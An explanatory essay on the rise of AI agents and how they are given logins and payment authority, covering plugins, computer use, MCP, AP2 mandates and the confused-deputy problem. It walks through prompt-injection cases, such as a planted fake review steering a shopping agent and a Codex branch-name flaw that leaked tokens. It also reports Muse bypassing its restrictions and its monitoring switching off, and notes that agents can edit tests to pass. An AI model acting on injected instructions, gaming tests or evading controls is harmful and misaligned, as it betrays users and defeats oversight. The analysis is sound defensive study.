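OpenAI connected ChatGPT to other companies' services on 23 March 2023 through *plugins*, announced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). A plugin's developer listed the operations that ChatGPT could request, and ChatGPT's context included the list. The first partners included the travel company Expedia and the grocery service Instacart. In a demonstration described in ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT found a recipe, put together an Instacart order for the ingredients, and sent the user to Instacart's site to check out.

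OpenAI was cautious about what its own plugins could do. Its browsing plugin could retrieve pages but not submit forms, much like WebGPT, and its plugin for running code had no internet connection. Before the launch, testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails.

Three months later, on 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced a more general method, available to all developers. A developer describes a function to the model, including its name and the information it needs. OpenAI had trained the models to recognise when a request called for one of these functions and to respond with structured data in the right format. For example, a request to email Anya about coffee next Friday becomes a call to `send_email`, with one field for the address and another for the message. The developer's program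 can then send the email or reject the call. The programmer Simon Willison described this as effectively an implementation of ReAct.

Developers could now let a model call almost any operation they could program, with less worry about whether their software could read its output. The training improved the format of the model's calls, but a correctly formatted call could still contain the wrong address. On the page that introduced the method, OpenAI warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could make the model perform unintended actions. As a partial remedy, it advised developers to ask users for confirmation before an application sent an email, posted online or bought something.

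### Control of a browser or desktop

With tool calling, somebody has to write each tool. A model can use an airline's booking system, for example, only if the airline or a developer provides a suitable function. Screen control removes this requirement. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public test version of screen control on 22 October 2024.

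Computer use runs the same loop, but the observations are screenshots. The harness passes one to the model, which works out how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move to reach a button. The model writes a tool call with those coordinates, the harness clicks there, and a new screenshot shows the result. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and was surprised by how quickly Claude learned to use other software.

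Early versions were slow and made mistakes. Claude saw a series of screenshots instead of video, so it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between two of them. While Anthropic was recording its demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. Another time, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks, though companies testing the feature were already trying jobs that took dozens or even hundreds of steps.

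Screen control adds to the risk from agents mostly by giving them more access. Expedia's plugin let ChatGPT use only the operations that Expedia had chosen. An agent that can click can use anything on Expedia's website that a customer can, including the cancel button, and Expedia may not know that the user is an agent. Anthropic argued that screen control mainly made it easier for the model to apply skills it already had, and that it was better to introduce it before models became dangerous enough to make mistakes catastrophic. It also acknowledged that screenshots from a computer connected to the internet could contain prompt injections.

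Google DeepMind followed on 11 December 2024 with Project Mariner, a research prototype that worked in the Chrome browser. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to U.S. subscribers of its $200-a-month plan. Operator could type, click and scroll in its own browser. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reports that the launch demonstration included a grocery order on Instacart, a search for concert tickets and a restaurant reservation.

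### Memory between sessions

An agent's context normally lasts only as long as its task. WebGPT's lasted for only one step, and a summary was its only record of earlier steps. An agent that works for someone over several weeks needs a record that outlasts a conversation.

Developers usually give an agent memory without retraining the model. The harness saves notes in a file or database, such as "prefers aisle seats" or "refund claim sent on 3 March", and later finds the relevant ones and adds them to the context. This lets the passenger's agent check for the missing refund a week after submitting the claim, or choose a seat without asking her again.

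Saved notes are only as reliable as what went into them. If the agent misreads an email and records that the passenger accepted a voucher, it may not look for the refund in any later session. A prompt injection can also last longer if the agent copies it into its notes.

### The Model Context Protocol

By late 2024, models could use tools, but developers still had to write a separate connector for nearly every combination of application and service. Connecting 10 AI applications to 50 services could take 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one connector, for a total of 60.

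On 25 November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed such a standard, known as MCP. A service's developer builds an *MCP server*, a program that offers the service's data and functions in a standard form. The AI application contains an *MCP client* that connects to the server. Willison (2024) explained that each server gives the model a list of its tools, which the model can then call. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, the workplace messaging service Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub and other services.

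OpenAI had predicted in its plugin announcement that open standards would emerge, and it later adopted one from its competitor Anthropic, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). About a year after MCP's launch, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* counted more than 10,000 active public servers and listed ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported MCP. Anthropic transferred the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. By July 2026, the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software packages. Far fewer people use MCP than that, since automated systems can download the same package repeatedly.

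The July 2026 version also made it easier for a server to request input from the user partway through a call. The server replies that it needs input, and the application gets the answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, said this would let its tools request confirmation before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. The people who build the server and the application still have to decide which actions require asking the user.

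Standard connectors make it much easier to give one agent access to several accounts. With the right servers, a user can connect an agent to her email, files and workplace chat in an afternoon, even if none of those services was designed for an agent that also uses the other two.

### Why AutoGPT mostly failed

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, a week after OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT then used GPT-4 to break the goals into smaller tasks and work through them with a web browser and files, without waiting for further instructions. It became the top trending project on GitHub.

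Auto-GPT had the agent loop and plenty of autonomy, but it was not very good at finishing tasks. A reporter who asked it to find a public figure's email address did not get the right one. Other users found it repeating the same subtask indefinitely. One user told a version named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude remarks on Twitter about people.

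One problem was that small errors accumulated. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task, it has about an 8% chance of completing a 50-step task (0.95^50). If it notices and repairs half its errors, it fails at 2.5% of steps, and its chance of finishing rises to 28%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is 78%. A chatbot's user can correct it after every answer, whereas AutoGPT relied mostly on its own feedback.

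The agent was also limited by how much text the model could take in. The standard version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, so the early steps of a long task no longer fitted. Developers blamed the endless loops on this limit, but it was probably not the only cause, because Yao and colleagues had seen the same kind of loop in runs of seven steps or fewer. Long runs were also expensive. At $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, 50 steps with a nearly full context would have cost about $12 for the input alone.

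Three things had changed by 2025. First, developers trained models on multi-step tasks, which the ReAct experiments had already suggested would help. When Google's smaller models were given only worked examples, ReAct was the worst of four methods. After training on 3,000 successful runs, it was the best, and a trained model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) outperformed one with 62 billion that had only examples. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind Operator combined the ability to interpret images with reasoning developed through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success.

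Second, contexts got longer. In June 2023 OpenAI released a version of its cheaper model, GPT-3.5, that accepted 16,000 tokens (about 20 pages). Within a year several companies had models that accepted more than 100,000.

Third, agents got better at recovering from errors. Anthropic reported that Claude would correct itself and retry when it met an obstacle, and Quartz reported that Operator could do the same or return control to the user if it needed help. The evidence for this change is the weakest of the three because it comes mostly from the makers' descriptions. It is also hard to know how much each change contributed, since the underlying models were improving in other ways at the same time. Agents were still far from dependable. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude scored 14.9% on a standard test of computer use, compared with 70–75% for people.

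### Coding agents

Programming was the first work that people gave to agents on a large scale. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI released Codex CLI, which runs on the programmer's computer, on 16 April, and a version that runs on OpenAI's computers a month later. By March 2026, more than 2 million people were using Codex every week.

Code suited agents partly because programmers already had ways to check it. A *test* is a small program that runs another program and compares the result with the correct one. For example, a test of an airline's refund software might check that a cancellation on Monday the 5th gives a deadline of Wednesday the 14th, seven business days later. The agent changes the code, runs the test and gets the message "expected 14, got 12". The two-day difference hints at the mistake, which is that the code counted weekends. The agent can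 fix it and rerun the test within seconds, without a person's help. There is no such test of whether the passenger in the flight booking will be happy with her seat.

Tests also help in training, because they can score millions of attempts automatically. AlphaZero learned from the results of games it played against itself, and a coding model can learn somewhat similarly from whether its code passes. A test score is less trustworthy than a chess result, though. A program can pass every test and still be wrong in a case nobody tested, and an agent with write access to the tests can edit them so that its code passes.

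Programmers could also undo an agent's mistakes easily. *Version control* software records every saved change to a project, so they could compare the agent's version with the previous one and restore the old code. The online version of Codex works on a copy of the project in a separate environment, usually for 1 to 30 minutes, and returns its changes with the test results and a log of the commands it ran. At first it had no general internet access while it worked, but OpenAI later added this as an option.

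Version control can restore files, but it can't recall an email or make a stolen credential secret again, and it may not bring back a customer database that the agent deleted. In March 2026, a security publication reported that researchers had found a flaw in Codex, since fixed, that let an attacker hide commands in the name of a *branch* (a separate line of changes to a project) and retrieve the user's GitHub access token. Experience with coding agents is therefore a rather optimistic guide to what happens when agents make mistakes in other people's accounts, where there are fewer tests and less can be undone.

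### OpenClaw and Muse

In 2026, general-purpose agents gained access to people's everyday accounts. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer. He first published it under another name in November 2025. It became widely known in January 2026, when he renamed it twice, the second time to OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can open files, run commands and control a browser. It stores its memory in text files, and a timer can start it without a new message. The user chooses the language model and which accounts to connect, so its access depends largely on how careful the user is.

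Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people who would never install something like OpenClaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Muse can read email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and pay, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. It remembers preferences between sessions and makes unprompted suggestions. Meta later introduced Muse in the UK, where people can also use it through WhatsApp, and listed chasing a refund among its possible tasks.

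Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's data centres. According to Constantin, a system called Sentinel controls the computer's connection to the internet, treats read and write access differently, and sets time limits on permissions. It allows low-risk actions and requires approval for consequential ones. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or card details and that it keeps a record of every action.

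### Release dates and what product documents can show

| Date | Release | What it could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT (OpenAI) | Search the web and quote pages, without submitting forms |
| October 2022 | ReAct (Princeton and Google) | Alternate written reasoning with actions |
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Request operations from outside services such as Instacart |
| 30 March 2023 | AutoGPT | Set its own subtasks and pursue them without further instructions |
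| 13 June 2023 | Function calling (OpenAI) | Write structured calls to any function a developer describes |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude computer use | Operate ordinary software through screenshots, clicks and typing |
| 25 November 2024 | Model Context Protocol | Connect to many services through one standard |
| 11 December 2024 | Project Mariner (Google DeepMind) | Carry out tasks inside the Chrome browser |
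| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Carry out consumer tasks in a browser of its own |
| February–May 2025 | Claude Code and Codex | Edit a whole software project, run its tests and revise the result |
| 9 July 2025 | Comet (Perplexity) | Act on pages in the browser that a person uses every day |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Do Operator's work from within ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | Offer ChatGPT's agent in OpenAI's own browser |
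| January 2026 | OpenClaw, under its present name | Take orders by messaging app and act on the user's own computer |
| 8 September 2026 | Muse (Meta) | Work across a consumer's accounts in the background and pay |

Some of these products are already gone. OpenAI has added a note to the top of *Introducing Operator* (2025) announcing the closure of the separate Operator site, and Google ended Project Mariner in May 2026.

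Most of what we know about these releases comes from the companies that made them. Their announcements are weak evidence of reliability, partly because the companies choose what to demonstrate. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) that every task in OpenAI's launch demonstrations was already easy to do without an agent. We also can't infer from a successful restaurant booking in a demonstration how often Operator would book the wrong evening. Admissions of failure are more believable. Anthropic, for example, had nothing obvious to gain by inventing the lost screen recording.

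When an independent catalogue agrees with a company's announcement, it may be repeating the announcement rather than adding evidence. For example, the AI Agent Index's entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* describes the system's intended uses by quoting Anthropic's announcement.

Meta says that it keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems, but Constantin notes that this is only a policy, not a property of the system, until Meta releases a planned version in which the company itself cannot see into the user's workspace. Meta also says that Muse asks before important actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Its announcement does not make clear whether Muse would also ask before clicking "accept" if an airline's website offered the passenger a voucher in place of her refund.

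## How agents are given logins and money

Before an agent can request a refund or book a seat, someone has to give it access to the airline account and a way to pay. The usual security advice is to grant only the access the task needs and to keep a log. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends both to companies that deploy agents. Individual customers often can't follow this advice, because many services offer no narrower way to grant access than sharing a password. Convenience also encourages people to grant more access. Joe Sullivan, a former chief security officer of Facebook, points out in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes these assistants useful can also endanger their users.

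### Passwords, browsers, tokens and accounts

| How the customer grants access | What the service sees | What the agent can do | How the customer withdraws it | Does the service's record show an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A normal login, perhaps from a new device | Nearly everything the customer can | Change the password and end open sessions | No |
| Browser that is already logged in | The customer's existing session | Anything that needs no fresh login | Log out, or close the browser to the agent | No |
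| Access token with a scope | A named application | The actions in the scope | Revoke the token or let it expire | It shows the application |
| Separate account for the agent | Another user | Whatever the customer shares with that account | Stop sharing, or close the account | Yes |
| Read-only open banking connection | An outside firm that the bank recognises | See balances and transactions | Cancel the consent | It shows the firm, but perhaps not the agent behind it |

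An agent with the passenger's airline password can usually change the contact address and the password, so in the worst case she loses the account. If she changes the password first, she may still have to end the agent's open sessions, because not every service ends them automatically.

Password managers, which store logins and fill them in, have started to serve agents too. *1Password will let you hand your data security over* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that 1Password had made it easier to let AI book or buy things. A manager can keep a password out of the model's context, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it. But an airline, for example, still receives the real password, which gives access to the whole account.

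A logged-in browser gives an agent almost as much power as a password would. After a login, the website stores a *cookie*, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to identify the session. When an agent clicks in that browser, the browser sends the same cookie. Some sites guard sensitive changes by asking for the password again, but an agent's ordinary actions still look like the customer's own. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the U.S. bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems could tell their activity from his, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Some businesses don't want agents at all. The restaurant booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned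 personal AI agent* (2026).

With an access token, the service enforces the limit. Under OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document sets out, an application that wants to read the passenger's mail sends her to the mail service's own page, where she logs in and sees what access the application is requesting. If she agrees, the service gives the application a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for a token. The application attaches the token to every later request, and the service checks the token's scope before acting on the request. If an agent with a read-only token follows instructions in a malicious email to forward her booking, the mail service refuses to send the message.

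However, the passenger can choose only from the scopes the service defines. If her mail service has no scope for "messages from this airline", she has to grant access to her whole mailbox and rely on the harness to filter it.

A separate account gives the clearest record of what the agent did. The passenger could set up an email address for her agent and forward only the cancellation notice to it. Whether this gives the agent less access than a token would depends on what she shares. Businesses already do something similar. Ward said that corporate treasury systems give software limited, logged authority to move money, and he expects consumer agents to need the same kind of permissions. A separate account works less well with an airline, because a new account in the agent's name would not contain the passenger's booking.

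To set up an open banking connection, a customer logs in at her bank and agrees to let an outside firm read her account. In the UK, starting a payment through such a connection requires a separate permission.

### Cards, sub-accounts and wallets

Suppose the passenger has $6,000 of unused credit on her card and wants her agent to buy something for at most $120. How much she could lose depends a lot on how she lets the agent pay.

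| Way of paying | Most the agent could spend | What the shop or bank sees | How she stops it | Does the record show an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card stored with a shop | $6,000, if the issuer's fraud checks don't object | A normal purchase by the customer | Remove or block the card | No |
| Single-use or agent-only card number | $120, if the issuer or wallet caps the number there | A card number that differs from her own | Cancel the number and keep the card | The issuer or wallet can tell |
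| Sub-account holding $200 | $200, or less with a spending limit | Activity in a separate account | Switch off the agent or withdraw the money | Yes, if only the agent uses it |
| Signed spending mandate for one purchase | $120 | The purchase, plus proof of what she authorised | Let it expire, or cancel it in the agent's app | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency wallet holding $200 | $200 | A transfer from a numbered address | Move the money to another wallet | Only if someone knows whose address it is |

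A single-use card number protects mainly against theft. If the shop's customer database leaks, thieves get a number that no longer works. But the number doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong item, because the one permitted purchase goes through normally.

Unlike a payment card, a cryptocurrency wallet is controlled with a secret key. Any software that can sign with the key can send the money, and there is no card issuer to reverse the payment. The simplest way to limit spending is to keep very little money in the wallet. Some wallets also have spending rules built into their software.

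### Protocols for paying through an agent

Limits like these work only if the AI company, the shop and the payment firms can pass them to one another. Several groups have published protocols for this since 2025.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how a payment works. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out. OpenAI sends the card details and an *allowance*, which limits how the card can be charged, to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to charge. In the sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment*, the allowance lets one named merchant charge up to $100 for one checkout before a set time.

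Under ACP, the merchant, not OpenAI, is the seller, so the merchant and its processor still handle refunds and *chargebacks*, in which a card issuer reverses a payment. Merchants also decide which agents to accept.

Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* reference requires the AI platform to sign each request to the payment processor using HMAC, a method based on a secret key that the two companies share. The signature shows that the request came from the platform but doesn't prove that the buyer agreed to the purchase, so the processor has to trust the platform about the buyer's consent.

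At least three payment processors (Stripe, Checkout.com and Adyen) support the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) or document an interface for it. In late August 2026, the protocol's website still invited merchants to apply for Instant Checkout, the feature for buying inside ChatGPT. An open application form is weak evidence of use, since a company can leave one up long after losing interest in the feature.

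The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions, American Banker reports. It replaces the card number with a token that the network can link to a particular agent. Visa's scheme, Intelligent Commerce, also uses tokens. In a related Visa protocol, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. Shops benefit because the money still moves over the card networks they already use.

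x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, is designed for software that pays for small online services, such as a single lookup in a database. It takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which websites had hardly ever used. The agent requests some data, and the server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server, or a company working for it, checks the signature and collects the money. The signature proves that someone or something with the wallet's key approved the payment, but it doesn't show that a person did.

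Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. AP2 can work with cards or with x402, and it goes furthest in recording what the customer agreed to. It is also designed with unusually little trust in agents. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection and tells them to treat every agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to do all the checking without using a language model. The documentation is only at version 0.2 and demonstrates the protocol with code samples, so AP2 was probably still at an early stage in 2026.

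### A mandate for one pair of shoes

Suppose the passenger tells her agent: "running shoes, at most 120 dollars, this week." She wants it to buy them without asking her again.

AP2 splits the customer's authorisation into a *checkout mandate*, which covers what the agent may buy and from which shops, and a *payment mandate*, which covers how much it may pay, to whom and by when. Each starts out *open*, as a list of conditions, and the agent later produces a *closed* version for one basket. AP2's term for this is "human not present" mode. If the customer is available to approve the final basket, she signs the closed mandates herself and doesn't need open ones.

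AP2's rule for items takes a list of product codes and has no category for shoes in general, so the agent has to turn her request for "running shoes" into specific products, say three models in her size from either of two shops. It drafts both open mandates and sends them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls, such as one in her phone's wallet app. The screen shows her the conditions, and she approves them with a fingerprint.

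The wallet app then signs both mandates. A digital signature is a number that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and the check fails if even one digit of the document has changed. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a program that stole them could not use them.

On Thursday the agent finds one of the three models for $104 plus $8 shipping. The shop signs a checkout listing the shoes and the $112 total, and the agent signs the closed mandates. Both mandates contain a *hash* of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If the shop or the agent changed the basket afterwards, the hash would no longer match.

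| Document | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | One pair from three models, at either of two shops | The passenger, through the trusted surface | The shop |
| Open payment mandate | At most $120, to either shop, by Sunday night | The passenger, through the trusted surface | The wallet, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
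| Checkout | One pair, with shipping, for $112 | The shop | The shop compares it with the hash |
| Closed checkout mandate | Approval of that checkout | The agent | The shop |
| Closed payment mandate | $112 to that shop, with the hash | The agent | The wallet, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Receipts | Success, or the reason for refusal | The shop and the payment processor, or the wallet if it refuses | Anyone who later examines a dispute |

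The agent first sends the payment mandates to the passenger's digital wallet, which holds the card details. AP2 calls the company in this role the *credential provider*. The wallet checks the signatures, the amount, the shop and the date, and returns a payment token. The agent sends this token to the shop with the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the shoes are on her list and that the basket hasn't changed, and then its payment processor charges the token.

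UCP, a wider shopping standard from Google that includes AP2's mandates, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. The division also limits what each party learns. The shop can verify which shoes she authorised without learning that she was willing to pay $120. Knowing that limit could tempt the shop to raise the price, and a shop that processes its own payments could still see it. The card issuer doesn't need to know which shoes she bought. If the network passes on the details, the issuer can learn that an agent made the purchase and that she approved enough to cover it.

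### When the basket comes to $135

Now suppose the only pair left costs $125, and shipping adds $10. The closed payment mandate is for $135 and the open one allows only $120, so the wallet must refuse. It returns an error and no payment token. The agent can't argue its way past the refusal, because the wallet's code only compares two numbers. The agent could write $120 in the payment mandate and leave the basket at $135, but then the payment would be $15 less than the total the shop had signed, and the shop would have no reason to send the shoes.

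If the wallet returns `invalid_mandate`, this attempt ends, but the agent can look for a cheaper pair until Sunday. If it returns `unresolved_constraint`, the agent can bring the passenger back to the trusted surface, where she can approve the $135 basket herself. The documentation defines `unresolved_constraint` partly as a failure to verify that a purchase meets the conditions, so it isn't entirely clear which error a wallet should return when the price is too high.

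The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its short example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the agent wrote 120 to mean dollars and the wallet treated it as cents, the wallet would reject anything over $1.20. The opposite error would be worse, because an agent that wrote 12,000 to mean cents ($120) could get permission to spend $12,000.

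Another weak point is the rule against using a mandate twice. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent to present the same open mandate again until it has received a rejection. But this rule applies to the agent, which the protocol otherwise treats as untrusted. The documentation asks developers to enforce the rule in the part of the agent's software that doesn't use a language model, and says wallets and networks "may" reject overlapping purchases. If the agent's software is faulty and the wallet doesn't check, the passenger could receive two pairs of shoes for $112 each.

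She may not sign the conditions herself, because AP2 also allows the company that supplies the agent to show them to her and then sign with the company's key. The shop then has to trust the company's claim that she agreed, much as an ACP processor has to trust the AI platform.

### Muse's passwords and payments

Meta's consumer agent Muse combines several of these methods. People can connect an email account so that Muse can read messages but not send them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

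AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* explains how Muse can log in to a website without the model seeing the password. A separate program stores the real passwords and tokens, and the model works with stand-ins. When Muse logs in to an airline's website, for example, the model enters the stand-in, and software at the edge of Muse's virtual computer replaces it with the real password as the request leaves. A malicious page that asked the model for the password would get only the useless stand-in. But because Muse is already logged in, the page could still try to persuade the model to do something harmful in the account.

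SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel, which guards this exit, checks each outgoing action against the permissions the user has granted and sends the user an approval request if none applies. A permission can be as narrow as one task or one transaction. According to Meta, the approval requests reach the user without passing through the model, so a prompt injection can't reword them.

Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox, according to Meta. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so an agent that could use those links might get into accounts the user had never connected.

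For most tasks, users can let Muse act without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts, but Muse needs approval for every purchase. If the passenger asked for shoes costing at most $120 and Muse found a $135 pair, she would see the purchase before paying, but she would have to notice the price herself. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start to approve requests reflexively. That is a good reason to let Muse do low-risk jobs without asking, but it also suggests that people who shop often may not read each purchase request carefully.

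Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from Stripe. According to Samler, in *What to know about Link*, new users prove their identity with a Social Security number or a driver's licence, and can then save a card, a bank account or a cryptocurrency account. Link gives Muse a one-time card number, so the shop never receives the real one. Link's purchase protections cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. They would probably help if Muse bought shoes in the wrong size, but a non-refundable flight on the wrong day would be harder to fix.

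When Muse launched in the U.S. in September 2026, Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service, was still "coming soon". By the time Muse reached the UK, it could use Shop Pay in supported stores, and Meta had promised to add PayPal.

Meta's system stores Muse's record of its actions and of every permission the user has approved. If Muse logged in to the airline with the passenger's password, the airline's log might show only that she had logged in, perhaps from an unfamiliar computer. If she later disagreed with the airline about who accepted a voucher, she would have to get the evidence from Muse.

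Nearly all of this describes how Meta designed the product, and much of it comes from Meta. There is some evidence that the product didn't always work as designed. According to AI Central, Reuters reported that employees testing Muse around launch week found that it had bypassed its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos, and that monitoring had switched itself off without explanation. It is unclear from the reports whether passwords or payments were affected, so they are better evidence about Muse's restrictions in general than about the controls described here.

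### Robinhood's separate accounts

The trading company Robinhood lets customers put money into a separate account for an AI agent, set a hard spending limit and shut the agent off with one tap. It has also launched a credit card for agents. American Banker notes that under the company's terms, the customer accepts "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

| | Muse | Robinhood's agentic accounts |
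|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Approval of each purchase | Limited money in a separate account |
| If the customer isn't paying attention | She may approve a bad purchase | The agent may lose what is in the account |
| Stopping the agent | Remove its access or disconnect a service | Press the off switch |

A separate account suits trading because the price might change while an agent waited for approval. It also provides two controls that Knight Capital lacked in 2012, an automatic financial limit and a quick way to disconnect. If an agent with $500 in its account failed as Knight's system did while the customer was asleep, the customer could lose no more than $500.

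But the limit doesn't make the trades better. If the agent loses 2% of the balance on each of 20 trades, $500 shrinks to about $334 (500 × 0.98^20), though no single trade looks alarming. The off switch helps only if the customer notices the losses.

### Bad purchases within the limits

Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told the American Banker conference that banks need to confirm four things about an agent's payment: that the right person is behind it, that the right agent is acting for that person, that the agent has permission, and that the person intended what the agent did. A signed mandate is good evidence of the first three, but it is weaker evidence of intent because it shows only what the person approved on a screen.

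Suppose a seller plants a fake review that instructs shopping agents to prefer the worst of the passenger's three models, at $119. The agent reads it and buys the shoes. The signatures are valid, the shoes are on her list and the price is under her limit, so the shop and the wallet have no reason to reject the order. AP2's documentation recognises this threat and relies on the limits to cap the damage, in this case at $120.

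The agent may also have been misled earlier, while drafting the mandate. If the fake review had already led it to list three bad models, the passenger would have seen three unfamiliar product names and probably approved them. The trusted surface guarantees that the conditions she sees are the ones she signs, but it can't show her a better pair that costs $80 at a shop the agent left out.

The cap can also be higher than it looks, because AP2 lets a customer authorise repeated purchases, for example once a month for a year. With a limit of $120 per purchase, the agent could spend $1,440. To prevent this, the passenger would have to add a total budget, and the wallet would have to keep a running total of the agent's spending. A spending limit also covers only money, so it wouldn't stop a misled agent from giving the shop her home address and travel dates while buying her a good pair of shoes.

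## Arguments that acting across accounts changes the risk

In the shoe example, every signature was valid, yet a stranger's fake review determined which shoes were chosen. The same trick works on a chatbot, with milder results. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a prompt injection that gets misleading text out of a chatbot can make an agent run code, leak data or do something irreversible. That explains why acting is riskier than answering, but it takes more argument to show that acting in five accounts is riskier than acting in one.

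### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because of that permission, and the billing information was lost.

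The code that wrote the notes had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed replacing file names with *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and permit writing to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for her output file. She would have none for the billing file, so she could not direct the compiler to write to it.

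An agent acts with its user's authority while reading text written by other people, so a stranger who can't forward the user's mail may get the agent to do it by putting instructions in that text. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation. They want software to check every tool call when it happens instead of relying on a credential granted at the start.

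Whether this counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which a logged-in user lacks a permission that the agent has, such as when an employee who may not see other people's salaries asks a company's agent for them. The passenger may forward her own mail, so her case would not count. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader sense, in which an attacker's content redirects an agent's legitimate authority. The broader sense seems closer to Hardy's story, provided we treat the stranger as the person giving the order.

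### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

Web programmers had a similar problem with databases. If a website pasted text from a search box straight into a database command, a visitor could type part of a command and make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the database language. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database can then compare the text with a list of surnames, for example, but will never execute it.

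Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The harness puts its own instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, and can train the model to ignore instructions inside it. Suppose a malicious sentence raises the chance that the model's next output is a call to `forward_email` from one in a million to one in five. Good training might reduce that to one in ten thousand, but nothing in the model's design guarantees zero. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks there may never be a complete fix.

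Even with better engineering, the passenger would still want her agent to follow some of the instructions it reads. The airline's email may tell customers to use a particular form and attach the booking confirmation, and an agent that ignored all instructions in emails could not claim the refund. The agent has to judge which requests serve her purpose, and an attacker can write a request that only appears to.

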